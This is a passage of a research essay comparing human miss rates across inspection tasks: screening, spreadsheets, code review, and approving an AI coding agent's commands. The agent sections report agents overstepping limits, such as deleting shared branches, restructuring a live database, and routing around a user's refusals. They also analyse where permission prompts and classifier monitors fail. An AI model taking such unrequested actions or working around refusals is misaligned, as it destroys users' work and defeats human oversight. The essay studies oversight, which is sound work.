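The worst published results come from covert tests of airport security. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, a miss rate of 96%.

Seventy attempts are enough to show that screening failed badly against these testers, but too few to compare airports or types of weapon. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would put the failure rate between about 88% and 99%. The testers were also trying to beat the system, and an attempt could succeed because a scanner, a pat-down or a procedure failed, as well as because a person looking at a screen missed something. The failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a screener misses a weapon in an X-ray image of an ordinary bag.

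Controlled studies give a better view of individual screeners. Ann Speed, who contributed to the review by See and colleagues, has led seven studies with more than 1,000 screeners at ten American airports. Her team put computers that imitated the X-ray equipment at working checkpoints, so screeners judged images of mock luggage amid the usual noise and disorder. Differences between screeners were often much larger than the effects of anything the researchers changed.

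### Errors in spreadsheets

Checking a spreadsheet means working out what someone meant to calculate and deciding whether the formulas do it. This is more like checking an argument or a program than looking for cracks is. In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 undergraduates studying information systems inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Panko took steps to keep them from hurrying. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors.

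The students then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, and the groups found 83% of the errors. They pooled the errors their members had already found alone and found no new ones through discussion.

If the three members had missed errors independently, all three would have missed about 5% of them (37% × 37% × 37%). The groups actually missed 17%. Some errors were probably harder for everyone, although a group could also have dropped an error that one member had found.

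People also found 63% of planted spreadsheet errors across eight laboratory experiments with a total of 982 participants. In an experiment with eight errors on a single page, 113 business students found only about half, and those who worked on paper did better than those who used a screen.

In 14 laboratory studies, people who built spreadsheets alone made errors in about 3.9% of cells. At that rate, a sheet with 1,000 cells would contain about 39 errors, and a careful checker who found 63% of them would miss about 14. This calculation is only a guide, because students may do worse than professional accountants or analysts.

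### Why the results differ so much

Part of the spread comes from how visible the defects are. In preliminary results from the weapons experiment, See reported that the same inspectors, checking the same parts, had an accuracy of about 10% for some types of defect and 90% for others. In *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater*, Leach and Morris (1998) recorded error rates of 47% when divers relied on close visual inspection and 24% when they used magnetic particles, which gather at cracks and make them easier to see.

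A defect's size alone is a poor guide to how easily inspectors will find it. On the FAA's test panels, inspectors found longer cracks more often. Across the whole aircraft, however, length explained very little of the difference in how often inspectors found a crack, because the cracks lay in different structures and some were partly hidden. Mistakes in code or accounts vary in similar ways, so a large one is not necessarily easy to find.

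Clear standards make decisions easier. Drury and Dempsey contrast a missing machine guard, which is always a violation, with "poor housekeeping", where a safety inspector must decide how much untidiness is too much. Vague standards also leave room for outside pressure. Drury and Dempsey describe a factory whose customer found defects in shipments whenever it could not use the goods, for example during a strike. The factory later repackaged the same goods and sent them back, and the customer often complimented the improved quality.

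Inspectors in industry, like people in laboratory tests, probably miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare. Drury and Dempsey describe an experienced inspector who had never come across a crack in a titanium hub and missed one in a jet engine. The crack later caused an accident at Pensacola, Florida. By contrast, about a quarter of the tie-clips in the FAA's test were cracked. Swain and Guttmann associate the lowest hit rates in industry with defect rates of 1% or less, passive inspection and having to look for several types of defect at once. Professionals may therefore do worse at work than in tests with many planted defects.

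See and colleagues warn that inspectors with too little time miss defects and those with too much raise false alarms. In the FAA's test, inspectors who spent longer on the panels did not find more cracks. Those who were slower across all ten jobs did find more cracked tie-clips (a strong correlation of 0.77). But the three who found the most had also been the most active in inspecting Boeing 737s, so familiarity may explain their success better than pace does.

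Inspectors differ widely in accuracy, and the differences are hard to predict. The best inspector on the FAA's panels found three and a half times as many cracks as the worst, but doing well on the panels did not predict doing well on the tie-clips. Speed's team tested screeners' visual search, mental rotation, general intelligence and eyesight, but none of these, alone or combined, explained more than 4% of the variation in their accuracy. An employer would probably learn more by testing checkers on the actual work than by testing their general abilities.

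Tests may overstate how well inspectors perform on the job. In *An Evaluation of Human Factors Research for Ultrasonic Inservice Inspection*, Pond, Donohoo and Harris (1998) reviewed research on inspectors who use ultrasound to look for flaws in nuclear plants. They cite a report that these inspectors often perform well in training but poorly in the field, and conclude that managers and co-workers may influence performance more reliably than physical conditions such as heat and noise.

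Ultrasonic inspection requires more reasoning than most of the tasks above, since the inspector has to work out what might have caused a pattern on a screen. Pond and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Harris and McCloskey that linked success to four habits: forming and testing explicit hypotheses, avoiding premature conclusions, applying if-then logic and not disregarding evidence. Inspections that showed these habits had a success rate 400% better than those that did not. The study does not show that teaching the habits would produce a similar gain, because better inspectors may be more likely to have them already.

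## Code reviewers tested with known defects

When an AI system writes software, the person checking it usually sees each step as a set of changed lines. Programmers have reviewed changes like these in one another's code for decades before adding them to a product. The practice began as a formal procedure with assigned roles, written checklists and a meeting. Michael Fagan of IBM described this procedure in 1976. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), Fagan reported that inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing began.

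Fagan's inspections involved a team, and a company can count only the errors that somebody eventually finds. Individual reviewers have mostly done much worse in experiments where researchers knew the defects in advance.

### The early experiments

*Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes four experiments that compared reading code with testing it. The first was by Hetzel, and the others were by Myers, by Basili and Selby, and by Kamsties and Lott. Most of the readers worked out from the code what each program did and compared that with its specification. The testers ran the program and looked for wrong results.

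| Experiment | Participants | Programs | Average share of defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hetzel, 1976 | 39 students and professionals | Three, of 64 to 170 statements | About half |
| Myers, 1978 | 59 IBM developers | One, of 63 statements, with 15 faults | About a third |
| Basili and Selby, 1987 | 32 professionals with 1.5 to 20 years' experience | Three, of 147 to 365 lines, with 6 to 12 faults each | About half |
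| Kamsties and Lott, 1995 | 23 students | Three, of 260 to 282 lines, with 11 to 14 faults each | About half |

These averages combine reading and testing. Reading did worse than testing in Hetzel's experiment and better in Basili and Selby's, and in the other two the share of defects found did not differ significantly. A third to a half is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of the hit rate for reading alone.

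Myers's result is the most striking, because the program was short and the testers could continue until they thought they had found every defect. They neglected unusual inputs and overlooked many failures that their own tests had produced. Almost half a century later, people supervising a coding agent made both mistakes in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

Hetzel's best performers found two to three times as many defects as the worst, and tended to have taken more computer science courses. But Myers found no strong link between experience and results, and neither did Kamsties and Lott.

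### Security flaws

Code review today is less formal. A reviewer typically reads a change alone, on a screen, and comments on the lines that look wrong. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) simulated this by having 146 people review about 140 lines of Java code from a system for managing employees' holidays. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years' professional experience.

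The code each reviewer checked contained an ordinary bug, which made the program mishandle a borderline case, and one of two security flaws. The first flaw was an SQL injection. The program pasted a user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could type in part of a command and change what the database did. The second was a missing check on a number. The program accepted negative values, which gave the user an unintended benefit.

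Reviewers found the ordinary bug 52% of the time and the SQL injection 65% of the time. Only 14 of the 66 reviewers (21%) given code with an unchecked numeric input noticed that flaw. It has the same root cause as SQL injection, a failure to check what the user enters, and a similar remedy. But SQL injection is a textbook example, and many of those who caught it said it was common and easy to notice. A missing check on a number is less recognizable, and to find it the reviewer has to think of trying a negative number.

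Braz and colleagues then told the reviewers that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what or where, and invited those who had missed it to look again. The warning raised the share who found the SQL injection from 65% to 81%, and the share who found the unchecked number from 21% to 32%. Sixty of the 146 reviewers still never found their flaw. Eight of those who missed the unchecked number had mistaken the ordinary bug for the security flaw.

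Seventy people missed the ordinary bug on their first look, and none of them found it on the second. By then they had been told about a security flaw, so some may have seen the bug and not bothered to report it. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that directing reviewers towards one kind of defect does little to help them find other kinds.

A warning works better if reviewers get it before they start. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, about 70% of them with three or more years' experience, reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote users' unencrypted passwords into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers have long known how to break. Some reviewers got no special instructions, while others were told to look for security problems, some of them with a checklist.

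| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the passwords in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

One sentence of instruction helped reviewers more than years of experience appear to. The share who spotted the MD5 flaw roughly tripled. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

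Reviewers were not good at explaining why they missed defects. Among those who received no instructions and missed MD5, the most common explanation was a lack of knowledge or experience. But most reviewers told to think about security spotted it, and because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, about as many in each group should have known that MD5 was unsafe. Many of those who missed it without instructions probably knew enough to object but did not consider whether it was safe.

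Even so, reviewers who knew they were looking for security problems missed the logged passwords more than half the time. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws, which suggests that specialists do better, though two people are too few to estimate a rate. Some of the gain from the instructions may have come from reviewers being more willing to report a possible problem.

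The rates without instructions are probably more relevant to someone approving an AI system's work step by step, because a person asked only whether a step is all right isn't told which danger to look for. An employer can tell them, but only after working out what is likely to go wrong.

### A bug's place in the list

Review tools usually list changed files in alphabetical order. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next file in the list. A file's name can therefore affect how much attention it gets.

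Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's position in a review affects how often reviewers find a bug in it. They had 106 people, 72 of them software developers, review five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. One bug denied some customers a 10% discount they were due according to a comment in the code. The other, a missing instruction, doubled the shipping charge for British customers. The researchers put one bug in the first file and the other in the last, and swapped them for about half of the reviewers.

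| | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount bug | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping bug | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount bug was statistically significant. The difference for the shipping bug was in the same direction but could easily be chance. Reviewers kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so the most likely explanation is that they were running out of attention or patience after four short files. When the researchers asked afterwards, about three-quarters said that the bug's position had not influenced whether they found it.

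Finding one bug did not make a reviewer more likely to find the other. Thirty people found neither and 26 found both, about as many as one would expect if finding one were unrelated to finding the other. Catching one bug is therefore little evidence that a reviewer has caught the rest.

Records from real projects suggest that position matters less in practice. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review before being merged. Of the files in first position, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. This measure is crude because a later fix may be unrelated to anything the reviewer missed. Position also depends on a file's name, and so partly on what kind of file it is. The experiment is better evidence that order can cause misses, but the records give reason to doubt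 that the effect is always as large as it was for the discount bug.

The experiments on modern review probably overstate how well reviewers perform, for two reasons. First, both teams led by Braz, and Fregnan's team, excluded participants who showed signs of not taking the review seriously. Fregnan and colleagues, for example, dropped people who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the task. This is sensible for studying what affects an honest attempt, but it removes the people most like rubber-stampers. Second, the researchers planted two defects in every change. Reviewers may do worse at work, where defects are less common, because of the low-prevalence effect.

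On the other hand, the participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code. A developer who knows the product might do better.

### The size of the change

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli found that reviews of small code changes were significantly more effective than reviews of larger ones. Their 50 participants, mostly professional developers, each reviewed one small change and two larger ones with planted defects.

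They also measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People with more of it were moderately better at finding defects spread across separate parts of the code, but it made almost no difference for other defects. A large change is probably harder to review partly because it has more places where a defect could be, and partly because the reviewer must remember one part while reading another.

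Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file would get a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. Fewer comments per file does not necessarily mean fewer bugs caught. Files were least likely to need a later bug fix when the pull request had around ten files, and more likely when it was much smaller or much larger.

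Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context. Alternatively, developers may make many small changes to code that is already causing problems, in which case more bugs would follow however good the review was. The records fit both explanations.

### Checklists

In the 2022 security experiment, neither checklist worked significantly better than simply telling reviewers to look for security problems. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws, and the shorter one contained only relevant items. Reviewers still missed the logged passwords 54% of the time.

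Braz and colleagues describe mixed results from older research on checklists. In one study, undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and made half as many false reports, but several other studies found no significant difference. A University of Zurich study led by Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves found that checklists made the search for errors more efficient, according to the Swiss magazine Horizons. Greater efficiency can come from saving time as well as from catching more errors.

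In *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (1999), Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich suggest why checklists may disappoint. People usually base checklists on past defects, which steers reviewers away from kinds of defect that nobody has caught before. Checklists often have too many questions and seldom explain how to answer them. Reviewers do not have to record how they reached an answer, and they must check everything in the document, which can overwhelm them with detail.

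Laitenberger and colleagues tested perspective-based reading, an alternative to checklists, with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Each reviewer took the viewpoint of someone who would use the code, such as a tester, and had to produce something from it, such as test cases or a diagram of which parts call which. Pairs of reviewers working this way found more defects than pairs using checklists, and spent less effort per defect. This is probably because reviewers have to understand code to write test cases for it, but can tick off a checklist without understanding the code.

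### Splitting a change into pieces

Even if people review small changes better, splitting a large change before review may not help, because the reviewer still has the same total amount to check. Approving a long task step by step is an extreme form of this splitting.

Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, directly tested the effect of splitting code changes into smaller ones. Their 28 reviewers were 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. The code came from a Java version of an arcade game, about 3,000 lines long. Everyone first added three small features to the game to become familiar with its code.

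They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files. Some gave one of the player's enemies new behaviour, and the rest moved the enemies' shared logic into one place. The researchers had planted three bugs. Half of the reviewers received everything in a single pull request, and the other half received two, one for each kind of change. All of them could consult the rest of the game's code.

| | One combined pull request | Two separate pull requests |
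|---|---|---|
| Bugs found, out of a possible 42 | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) |
| False reports | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Splitting the changes did not help reviewers find bugs. The split group found slightly fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They took about as long as the other group and were no better at answering questions about the purpose of the changes, although they rated the changes as better organised. One of the three bugs was found by only one reviewer.

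Of these four results, only the number of false reports differed significantly. One reviewer of the combined change, for instance, complained that the code never used a variable that actually determined how many times a loop ran. Screen recordings showed that people with separate pull requests more often opened related files to see how the code fitted together. Di Biase and colleagues think this explains why these reviewers made fewer false reports.

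The evidence for that finding is weaker than it looks. Six people in one group made one false report each, compared with one person in the other. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.03, but an exact test of those counts gives about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They also tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater risk of a chance result.

It also does not show that splitting improved discrimination. A stricter decision threshold would produce both fewer hits and fewer false reports. d′, which measures discrimination separately from the threshold, cannot be calculated here because a reviewer may comment on any line, or on several at once, so there is no fixed number of sound items from which to work out a false alarm rate.

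With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on the hit rate. Judging from the spread of the scores, splitting could do anything from lowering the hit rate by about 27 percentage points to raising it by about 13. A large improvement is unlikely under these conditions, but a modest one is possible. An earlier study by Tao and Kim gives some reason to hope for one, since students did better on review tasks, in about the same time, when the changes had been separated by purpose.

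Both studies split changes into pieces that each made sense alone. An AI agent's work may reach its checker in hundreds of fragments that do not. The time spent moving between fragments could also add up. In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, among reviewers who found a second bug, the median time between finding the first and the second was 6.3 minutes when the change was split and 3.7 minutes when it was not. The difference was not significant, but the researchers suspected that opening a new pull request and understanding different code had slowed reviewers down.

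### Code written or reviewed with AI

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people supervising a coding agent fixed 39% of the silent defects. That rate is within the range found in the early experiments, even though the supervisors could run tests and question the agent.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a much larger exercise. A teaching platform planted small, realistic bugs in AI-generated code, alongside the AI's own mistakes. The researchers analysed 2,636 student sessions, including 6,071 follow-ups to buggy code. The planted bugs came with feedback, so the exercise is better evidence of how students repair faulty code than of how often they would notice it unaided.

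Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI assistance reported more minor problems but did not report a greater number of serious ones. A manager who counted comments would think the reviews had become more thorough, even though serious bugs got through as often as before.

None of these results gives a general hit rate for AI-written code. In the security experiments, the rate before reviewers were prompted ranged from 3% to 65% depending on the flaw, so the rate for AI-written code depends heavily on which mistakes the AI system makes. If newer systems avoid the errors that people recognise at a glance, reviewers could catch a smaller share of the remaining errors even as the code improves.

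### Bugs with causes outside the lines shown

Reviewers did best with defects they could recognise on sight, such as the SQL injection. They did worse when they had to think of something the code did not mention, such as a negative number or the later contents of an error log. The hardest bugs are probably those whose cause lies outside the lines shown, because the reviewer must suspect a problem and then look for the evidence.

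Few of these experiments tested bugs whose evidence is scattered across the code. Fregnan's team and both of Braz's teams made their changes self-contained, so reviewers could find every planted defect without opening another file. Their hit rates therefore apply to the easier case. Finding defects spread across the code was linked to working memory, which supports the idea that scattered evidence makes a bug harder to find.

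People also tend to assume that someone or something else has dealt with what they cannot see. One reviewer who did not flag MD5 in the 2022 experiment had assumed that another part of the software controlled that setting. Another assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

When work is cut into smaller steps, more bugs can be seen only by reading several steps together. Suppose an AI agent changes a function to return prices in cents instead of dollars. The change is tidy, and the checker approves it. Forty steps earlier, the same checker approved a line that charges the customer the function's result in dollars, which was correct at the time. A reviewer who saw both steps together might notice that customers will now pay a hundred times too much, but neither step looks wrong by itself.

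## People approving an AI agent's commands one at a time

Some of an AI agent's mistakes never appear in the code a reviewer reads. While writing a program, a coding agent also searches files, installs software and runs commands on the user's computer, and any of these actions can do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's records. Its agent once misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared store of code. Another time, it tried to restructure a database in live use.

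Claude Code originally showed a permission prompt by default before running a command or changing a file. This is a very simple form of step-by-step approval, since the user sees one small action and answers yes or no.

*AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of records from agents working on the code-sharing site GitHub, has an average of 45.6 actions per session, 37% of them on the command line. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. These sessions contained about 2 million actions, or roughly 110 each, and more than 45% of the actions were commands, so an average session included about 50 commands. Some actions, such as reading a file, usually need no approval, but Anthropic estimates that developers still have to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day in response to prompts.

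### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The 13.6% refusal rate quoted in the first section comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The dangerous command each tester saw partway through was only text in a prompt, so approving it did no harm.

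Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, a setting in which an AI model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block each action in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped the remaining 110.

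| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The testers' decline could be a vigilance decrement, or the low-prevalence effect developing as they saw more harmless prompts.

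But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, which would make them a larger share of those tested late. Suppose that careful testers refuse 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones refuse 5%, however long they have been working. If 60% of those tested early were careful and all of those tested late were hasty, the refusal rates would be 17% and 5%, even though nobody had become less attentive. A fairer comparison would be between early and late refusal rates among only the testers who saw more than 50 prompts, but Anthropic's article does not include one.

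### How much weight the result can bear

The experiment had 1,053 testers, so the margin of error is small, putting the refusal rate between about 12% and 16%. The bigger doubts are about who ran the experiment and how well it represents ordinary work.

Anthropic was justifying a product change in the article, which announced that auto mode would become the default on several of the company's plans. The experiment made the old default look bad. Willison wanted independent confirmation of other safety claims in the article but readily accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval. The experiments described below also found many misses, though far fewer than this one.

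The testers were not working on their own systems, so they had no files or customers to lose. They may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm, or that refusing a command would hold up work they were being paid to finish. People protecting their own work would probably refuse more often. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often harder to recognise.

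It is also unclear how many testers understood what they were approving. The article calls them professional testers, but its chart caption calls them developers. Some misses may be due to lack of knowledge as much as inattention.

Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, it is also unclear whether one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or whether everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An employer could fix the problem by finding the careful people only in the first case.

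The classifier's 89% also needs caution, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% and Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this experiment. In the company's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, so it was probably not blocking indiscriminately here. But in those tests it also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

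Anthropic acknowledged at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier does better than a typical person clicking through prompts, but it did not compare the classifier with someone who checked each action carefully.

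Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Unlike the testers, these users were working on their own projects. The AI model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and those who approve actions manually may do so because their work is riskier. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

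### When a third of the commands are threats

People did much better in a browser game by Alex Wauters, which gave players 60 seconds to approve or deny an AI agent's commands. The post introducing the game, scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, told readers they were the last line of defence and asked how well they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (August 2026) reports results from more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed about a third of the threats.

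Players missed only 12% of the obviously destructive commands. They missed threats much more often when the harm was not visible in the command itself, even if the text above the prompt revealed it. Code reviewers have the same difficulty with bugs whose causes lie outside the lines shown.

The players' hit rate came with false alarms. About 35% of them caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked one harmless command, which cleared out old files before a program was rebuilt, 45% of the time. However, 7% of players approved every command.

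Misses fell over the first few commands of a run and rose again towards the end. Wauters sees signs of fatigue in this, but a run lasted only a minute, which is a very short time to get tired. Wauters acknowledges that players trying to fit in a few more commands before time ran out would produce the same pattern.

In a third experiment, 34 people who do not work in software approved or denied each of an AI assistant's 18 actions during a simulated day of email, travel and banking (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants approved these seven 40% of the time.

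Some of those approvals were hardly mistakes. 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. They approved 32% of the remaining actions, close to the miss rate in the game. People whose job is to judge such actions may also disagree about them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers rated the riskiness of 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A miss rate for agent actions therefore depends partly on who decides which ones are bad.

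| Experiment | Share of prompts that were bad | Bad actions approved | Sound actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 86% | Not reported |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | About 34% | No overall figure |
| Yan (every action approved by hand) | 39% | 40% | 6% |

### Why the miss rates differ so much

The most obvious difference between the game and Anthropic's experiment is prevalence, and a rough calculation suggests that it could account for much of the gap in hit rates. The calculation assumes that the game's players had a d′ of 1.8, based on Yan's figures, and that one command in 50 was a threat instead of about one in three. If the players had raised their threshold as far as the rule for the best threshold implies, their hit rate would have dropped from 66% to about 8%. In the 2005 laboratory search for rare tools, people appeared to move their threshold only about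 half that far. If the players had done the same, their hit rate would have dropped to about 30%. The testers' hit rate in Anthropic's experiment was 13.6%, which is between the two.

Players also knew that they were looking for threats, while the testers thought they were in a coding study. Warnings can make a large difference, as they did in the experiments on security flaws in code. Yan's participants had a milder warning, since they first answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do.

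Time pressure probably made the game harder, but people may not use much more time when they have it. Players averaged about ten decisions per run, or roughly six seconds each, while Yan's participants had no time limit and still took only about eight seconds per decision.

Self-selection probably helped the players. Many came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and people who choose to play a game about security are likely to know more about it than most. The figures are for runs, not people, so some players may have played repeatedly. The game also froze for a few seconds after a mistake, which gave players immediate feedback that most users of real agents don't get.

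The experiments differed in all of these causes at once, so no one can say exactly how much of the gap each one explains. But the testers' situation was closer to ordinary work in the ways that matter most here, because they had no specific warning and almost all the prompts they saw were harmless. Their miss rate is therefore a better guide than the game to how people treat routine prompts. The game is more useful for judging what people can recognise when they are looking.

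An agent could ask only about suspicious actions, but Yan's experiment suggests that this would not automatically make people check them carefully. A second group of 44 people saw only ten prompts, because an AI model had already allowed the other eight actions. Seven of the ten prompts concerned actions that went too far, and people approved these 46% of the time, slightly more often than the group asked about every action. Both groups met bad actions often, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people behave when bad actions are very rare.

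People may also change their minds when they see a request. Yan had a third group set general rules in advance, and most chose to have the assistant ask them each time. The assistant then asked to take 56 excessive actions that the same participant had earlier said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. All three groups nevertheless reported feeling highly in control.

### How people handle prompts at work

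Many users no longer approve every command. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Some had allowed every command, and many more had a rule that was nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

This makes the 97% approval rate even harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that users still see. The rate in Anthropic's earlier post was 93%, so refusals have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may be paying less attention, or the agent may be proposing fewer actions that deserve refusal.

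Experienced users skip more approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That may be sensible, but an interruption can come after the action has already run. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Habituation at the Gate* that reviewers also became more lenient when approving AI-written code.

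Users' own accounts are mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

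More than three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they had not expected. If they do, they should catch more of the dangerous commands than the overall approval rate would suggest. But people may overstate their care, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most commands that were clearly dangerous.

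Developers who review an AI agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful when approving its commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as accessing the internet or reading secret files. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

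Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many actions they approved. Approving without close review can also be reasonable, for example when the agent works in an isolated environment, so the survey is a better measure of people's habits than of how often they miss a harmful action.

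### Plans and single commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. In Baumann and colleagues' records, the step at which the agent finishes planning and asks to begin made up 0.1% of all actions but was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. Some of those interruptions were presumably users declining the plan, so this may be the same behaviour measured in another way.

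Users may well scrutinise plans more, as Anthropic infers from the contrast, but the figures do not prove it. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If a plan contained 16 decisions and users objected to each with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, they would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) while being no more critical of each decision than they are of each command. Users may also reject a plan simply because that is a convenient way to ask for changes, whereas they seldom have reason to refine a routine command.

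The evidence is better that people are ready to judge the questions a plan raises. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users know what they wanted, so they can compare a plan with that. To judge a command, they may need to know what it does on a particular computer and which files the agent has already changed.

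Approving single commands also gives people little control over the agent's approach. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and took another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Rejecting a plan comes closer to ruling out an approach than refusing a single command does.

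These findings suggest that people should often review units larger than a single command. Each unit should be large enough to show what the agent is trying to achieve, and there should be few enough that people still read each one. But a sensible plan can lead to a dangerous command it never mentioned, so approving the plan cannot replace checking the commands. People can also miss faults in larger units. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people confidently accepted whole programs with silent defects. None of these studies planted errors in plans, so we can't tell from the 39% rejection rate how many bad plans users approve.

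## Long runs of judgments in hospitals and courts

The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, but they had nothing personally at stake. Radiologists and judges also make one small decision after another for hours, and their mistakes can lead other people to lose their health or freedom. Their records are a better test of whether the decline that Mackworth saw in the laboratory also appears in experts at work.

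### A million women's mammograms

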